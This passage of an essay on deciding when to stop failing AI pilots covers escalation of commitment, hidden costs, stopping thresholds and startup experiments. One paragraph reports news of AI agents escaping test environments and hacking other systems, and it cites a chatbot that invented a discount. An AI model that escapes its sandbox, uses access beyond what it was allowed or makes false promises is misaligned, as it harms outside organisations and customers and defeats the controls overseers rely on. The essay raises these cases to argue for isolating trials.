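Distance from a project may make it easier to abandon. Devigne, Manigart and Wright, in *Escalation of commitment in venture capital decision making*, followed 1,060 investments in 684 European technology companies. Domestic investors tended to keep backing failing companies, while foreign investors efficiently stopped backing them. The two groups may have chosen different companies, but the result fits the common advice to let an outsider judge a project.

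Having a better alternative may also make it easier to drop a weak project. *On the Return to Venture Capital* (Jovanovic and Szentes, 2007) models venture capitalists as so scarce that they are eager to drop a weak startup for a new one. Guler's investors evidently weren't so eager. Still, a manager deciding whether to extend a pilot should at least see the best idea waiting for the same money and staff.

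### "The next release will fix it"

AI teams have an unusually good excuse for continuing a failing experiment, because the next model really might solve their problem. They can make this argument after every failed trial, and nobody can prove them wrong in advance.

When a better model is on the way, it usually makes sense to stop a failed pilot now and retest later. Suppose the freight company's failed quoting pilot costs $6,000 a month to keep running and would cost $15,000 to restart after a break, and the next model has a 50% chance of being good enough. If the company shelves the pilot, it restarts it only if the new model passes a quick check on old quotes, so the expected cost is $7,500. Keeping the pilot running is cheaper only if the new model arrives within about five weeks.

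A team that wants to continue should first show that the model is the obstacle, since a new release won't fix errors caused by a missing surcharge table. It should then show how earlier releases did on the same quotes. Suppose the tool got 20% of them wrong with one model, 15% with the next and 11% with the latest, and the company can accept 2%. Each release has removed about a quarter of the mistakes, and at that rate the tool needs six more releases, so the next one won't be enough. If the figures were 20%, 8% and 3%, waiting for one more release would be reasonable.

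Before the next model comes out, the team should also write down the error rate it expects from that model and agree to stop if the model does worse. If a team has promised three times that the next release would fix the problem and been wrong each time, managers have good reason to ignore a fourth promise.

### Costs that the budget leaves out

Two clerks who spend three weeks checking quotes put in about 240 hours, which costs $9,600 at $40 an hour. If the freight company's $20,000 covered only the supplier's fees, the trial cost nearly $30,000.

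Spending on the technology itself can also exceed the plan. *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (Blake, 2026) cites the investment firm Menlo Ventures as saying that companies spent 2.5 times their initial AI budgets in 2025. Some may have chosen to spend more because early results were good. But if every $20,000 pilot went over budget by that much, the profitable portfolio with a 5% success rate would lose money.

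A spending cap is the simplest protection against unexpected costs. *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (Love, 2026) describes a trial at Britain's Department for Business and Trade of a tool that found and summarised news about companies. One user accidentally set off thousands of searches with a bulk search, at a few pence each, but a strict limit stopped them. At 5p each, 5,000 searches would have cost only £250, but an automated job repeating the mistake every hour would cost £6,000 a day.

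Prototypes at the department sometimes raised expectations about how quickly it could build the full version. Its teams now explain each prototype's limits and give access only to people who need to test it. Otherwise a manager may promise colleagues a finished tool before anyone knows whether it works, which makes the project more embarrassing to stop.

A dropped pilot can also keep costing money if nobody shuts it down. Thirty forgotten pilots that each cost $500 a month for subscriptions and hosting add up to $180,000 a year, and some may still have access to customers' data. If a pilot's accounts and permissions expire automatically, anyone who wants to keep it running has to ask for an extension and explain why.

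### When a small trial can do large damage

A trial can cost other people more than it cost to run. *Lessons from 5 Enterprise AI Failures* (Blake, 2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in 2024 after its chatbot invented a discount. The sum was small, but a chatbot can make the same false promise to thousands of customers.

Blake also describes how Australia's Commonwealth Bank cut call-centre jobs because of AI, then reversed the cuts within weeks, in August 2025, after a union produced evidence that calls had risen. A company can switch off a tool in a day, but it can't so easily undo the dismissal of the people who used to do the work.

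The freight company limited its risk by having clerks check every draft, which works only if they check carefully. If the tool gets 20% of quotes wrong and the clerks catch 95% of the mistakes, 1% of quotes go out wrong. If a better tool gets 2% wrong, but the clerks rarely find anything and catch only half of the mistakes, 1% still go out wrong. The consultancy Thoughtworks calls such an empty approval step "human in the loop theater", as Blake reports. The company could slip a few deliberately wrong drafts into each week's work to see whether the clerks still notice.

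AI agents can even harm organisations that have nothing to do with the trial. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. A company that gives an agent working passwords or open internet access could lose more than the pilot's budget. The insurer could avoid most of these dangers by starting with closed claims, where no customer is waiting for a decision, on a computer with no outside connection.

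The property website Zillow lost far more by expanding before it knew whether its forecasts were good enough. In 2018 it began buying homes based on its forecasts of what it could resell them for. It started in a few cities and grew quickly, then announced in November 2021 that it would close the business because prices had proved too hard to predict. Blake calls this a $200 million blunder, but Zillow's accounts show a write-down of about $304 million on its homes in the third quarter of 2021 alone.

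A forecast that is too optimistic about the whole market will be wrong about nearly every home, so buying more homes doesn't average out the error. If a company pays $350,000 per home and its forecasts are 5% too high, it loses $17,500 on each, or $1.75 million on 100 homes and $175 million on 10,000. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a company can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average.

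A home-buying company could limit its losses by capping how many homes it owns until it has resold the first few hundred. This would be slow, since a six-month forecast takes six months to check. The company should also be wary of good results in a rising market, because rising prices can hide that it paid too much.

### Too many small pilots, or too few

Pilots compete for the same people, so a company can waste money even if each one is cheap. In *Beware the AI Experimentation Trap*, Furr and Shipilov warn about scattered pilots unconnected to business value. They rely on the weak claim that 95% of AI investments bring no return, but the problem they describe doesn't depend on that claim.

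Suppose the insurer's best claims specialist can spare 400 hours a year for AI trials. Checking 500 claims takes her about 83 hours, so she can test four systems this thoroughly. If she splits her time among twenty teams instead, each gets 20 hours, enough to check only 120 claims. A system that badly mishandles one claim in 100 then has a 30% chance of showing no such mistakes, compared with less than 1% in a trial on 500 claims.

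In INSEAD Knowledge, Furr and Shipilov recommend choosing problems by how severe they are, how often they occur and how many people have them. They say a baby monitor that detects breathing trouble does well on all three, while a scheduling tool for apartment managers does not. They also point out that most spending goes to sales and marketing pilots, although the biggest returns typically come from work customers never see.

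Choosing a few projects too early is also a risk, because the insurer gains nothing from four thorough trials if none of the four systems is any good. Managers can often judge in advance how much a problem matters, but not whether AI can solve it. Even at a successful venture firm, partners' initial scores for startups barely predicted returns. Furr and Shipilov partly agree, since they want experiments to be cheap enough to repeat and warn against building a company-wide system on the first day.

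The insurer could get some of the benefits of both by limiting the specialist's hours instead of the number of ideas. It could test all twenty systems on the same 50 old claims, have a computer mark the answers, and send her only the best four. Fifty claims are too few to reveal rare mistakes, but they will quickly show which systems can't read the forms.

### Rules that make stopping easier

The Department for Business and Trade has completed more than a dozen AI experiments and aims to finish each in a few weeks. Some of the early ones took longer than expected because the teams had no clear measures for deciding when to stop. Teams now fill in a template that sets out the smallest meaningful test, the measures of success and the threshold for continuing.

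The template also states each idea in one sentence, using the form "given … can we … so that …". For a human resources (HR) tool, the team asked whether, given the department's HR policies, it could accurately answer common questions so that staff wouldn't need to contact the HR team.

The freight company still has to define "accurately" with a number. It could ask whether, given the current surcharge table, the tool can draft 100 quotes with no more than two wrong prices, so that clerks spend half as long on each. It should also allow for luck, because a tool that gets 2% of quotes wrong in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of making more than two mistakes in 100. A strict cut-off would therefore often reject a tool that is good enough.

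A better rule has a middle range. The company could go ahead after two mistakes or fewer, stop after eight or more, and pay for one more test on 200 quotes after three to seven, before making a final decision. A tool as bad as the one in the original trial, which got about 20% wrong, would almost never make fewer than eight mistakes. If the company agrees the price of the second test in advance, the team can't turn one extension into several.

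The department also tries to make its results easier to interpret. Early on, it couldn't easily tell whether a wrong answer came from the AI model or from an outdated document. Its teams now tidy the source material and test with realistic, current data. They look for a senior sponsor before they begin, and ask experts and decision-makers to commit their time throughout. These steps seem sensible, but Love doesn't report how many experiments the department stopped or what they cost, so the template's effect is unknown.

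A threshold is useful only if someone will apply it. McGrath and colleagues list a dozen conditions from earlier research that help organisations abandon projects, and many concern people. A company can bring in a new manager, ask someone other than the project's initiator to evaluate it, state the spending limit publicly, or make a bad result less threatening to the team.

The list draws on Montealegre and Keil's study of the baggage-handling system at Denver's airport. Managers there recognised the problem, re-examined their plan, searched for alternatives and then exited. Stopping is easier with an alternative ready, and the freight company has one because its clerks can still write quotes themselves.

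Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, are fairly optimistic about rules of thumb, and suggest that organisations invent them to counter their biases because ignoring good options is costly. Guler's study of venture capital gives some reason for caution, since she found that safeguards against individual bias can create political pressures. A committee might keep a bad pilot going because no member wants to be blamed for ending it.

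### Does it help to test hypotheses?

The best evidence on stopping rules comes from startup founders. In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 116 Italian startups to two groups. Both had ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to predict how their idea would perform and test those predictions rigorously, as scientists do.

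For example, a founder in a later trial believed that customers who weren't good with technology wanted solutions instead of technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as usual.

In the 2020 study, founders with the scientific training performed better and made more major changes to their ideas. The evidence on stopping was weak, and the researchers reported only that these founders "do not drop out less" than the others. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three new ones. The table shows how the training changed the results in each trial.

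| Trial | Firms | Change in chance of stopping | Change in average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 (the original) | 116 | +3.5 percentage points | +€10,800 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,500 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,300 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,200 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€7,000 |

The original trial was too small to distinguish its 3.5-point increase from chance, but the combined increase of 9.8 points is much clearer. That increase is substantial, given that about a third of all the firms stopped during the study. Founders with the scientific training also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

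The revenue gain is less certain. Many of the firms earned nothing, while one gained almost €1.5 million, so a few successes could strongly affect the average. In three of the four trials, the gain was too uncertain to rule out chance. The combined result is stronger, but a company can't use it to predict how much its own revenue will rise.

The larger study also revised the finding about changes of direction. The training didn't clearly increase the total number of major changes, but it made founders 8.3 points more likely to change direction exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. This is relevant to Adner and Levinthal's worry about movable goals because it suggests people can learn to change a plan without changing it endlessly.

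According to Innovation Growth Lab, about 80% of the training content was the same for both groups, including the value of experimentation. The benefit therefore seems to come from working out beforehand what an experiment should show. But the training changed founders' habits only slightly. It raised the researchers' rating of how scientifically founders made decisions by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

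Founders who stop projects more often might have become too critical. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) looked for this among the 382 founders in the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. The projects that scientifically trained founders dropped were not significantly more likely to have received outside funding than those the other founders dropped, and experts didn't rate them significantly higher. There was therefore no sign that the training led founders to discard better ideas, though this doesn't rule out that they dropped a few valuable ones by mistake.

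Coali and colleagues contacted the founders again about five years later. By then, the founders without scientific training had stopped more of their projects than those with it. Many of them had apparently just decided to stop later, probably after spending more. The scientifically trained founders had come up with more new ideas, and a larger share of their projects had led them to launch a company.

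These founders were deciding about their own, mostly early-stage projects. A manager may react differently if the company pays for a pilot but its failure could hurt her career. A large company could test this by randomly giving half of its AI pilot teams a template like the department's, then comparing how soon each half stops failing pilots and how much it spends on them.
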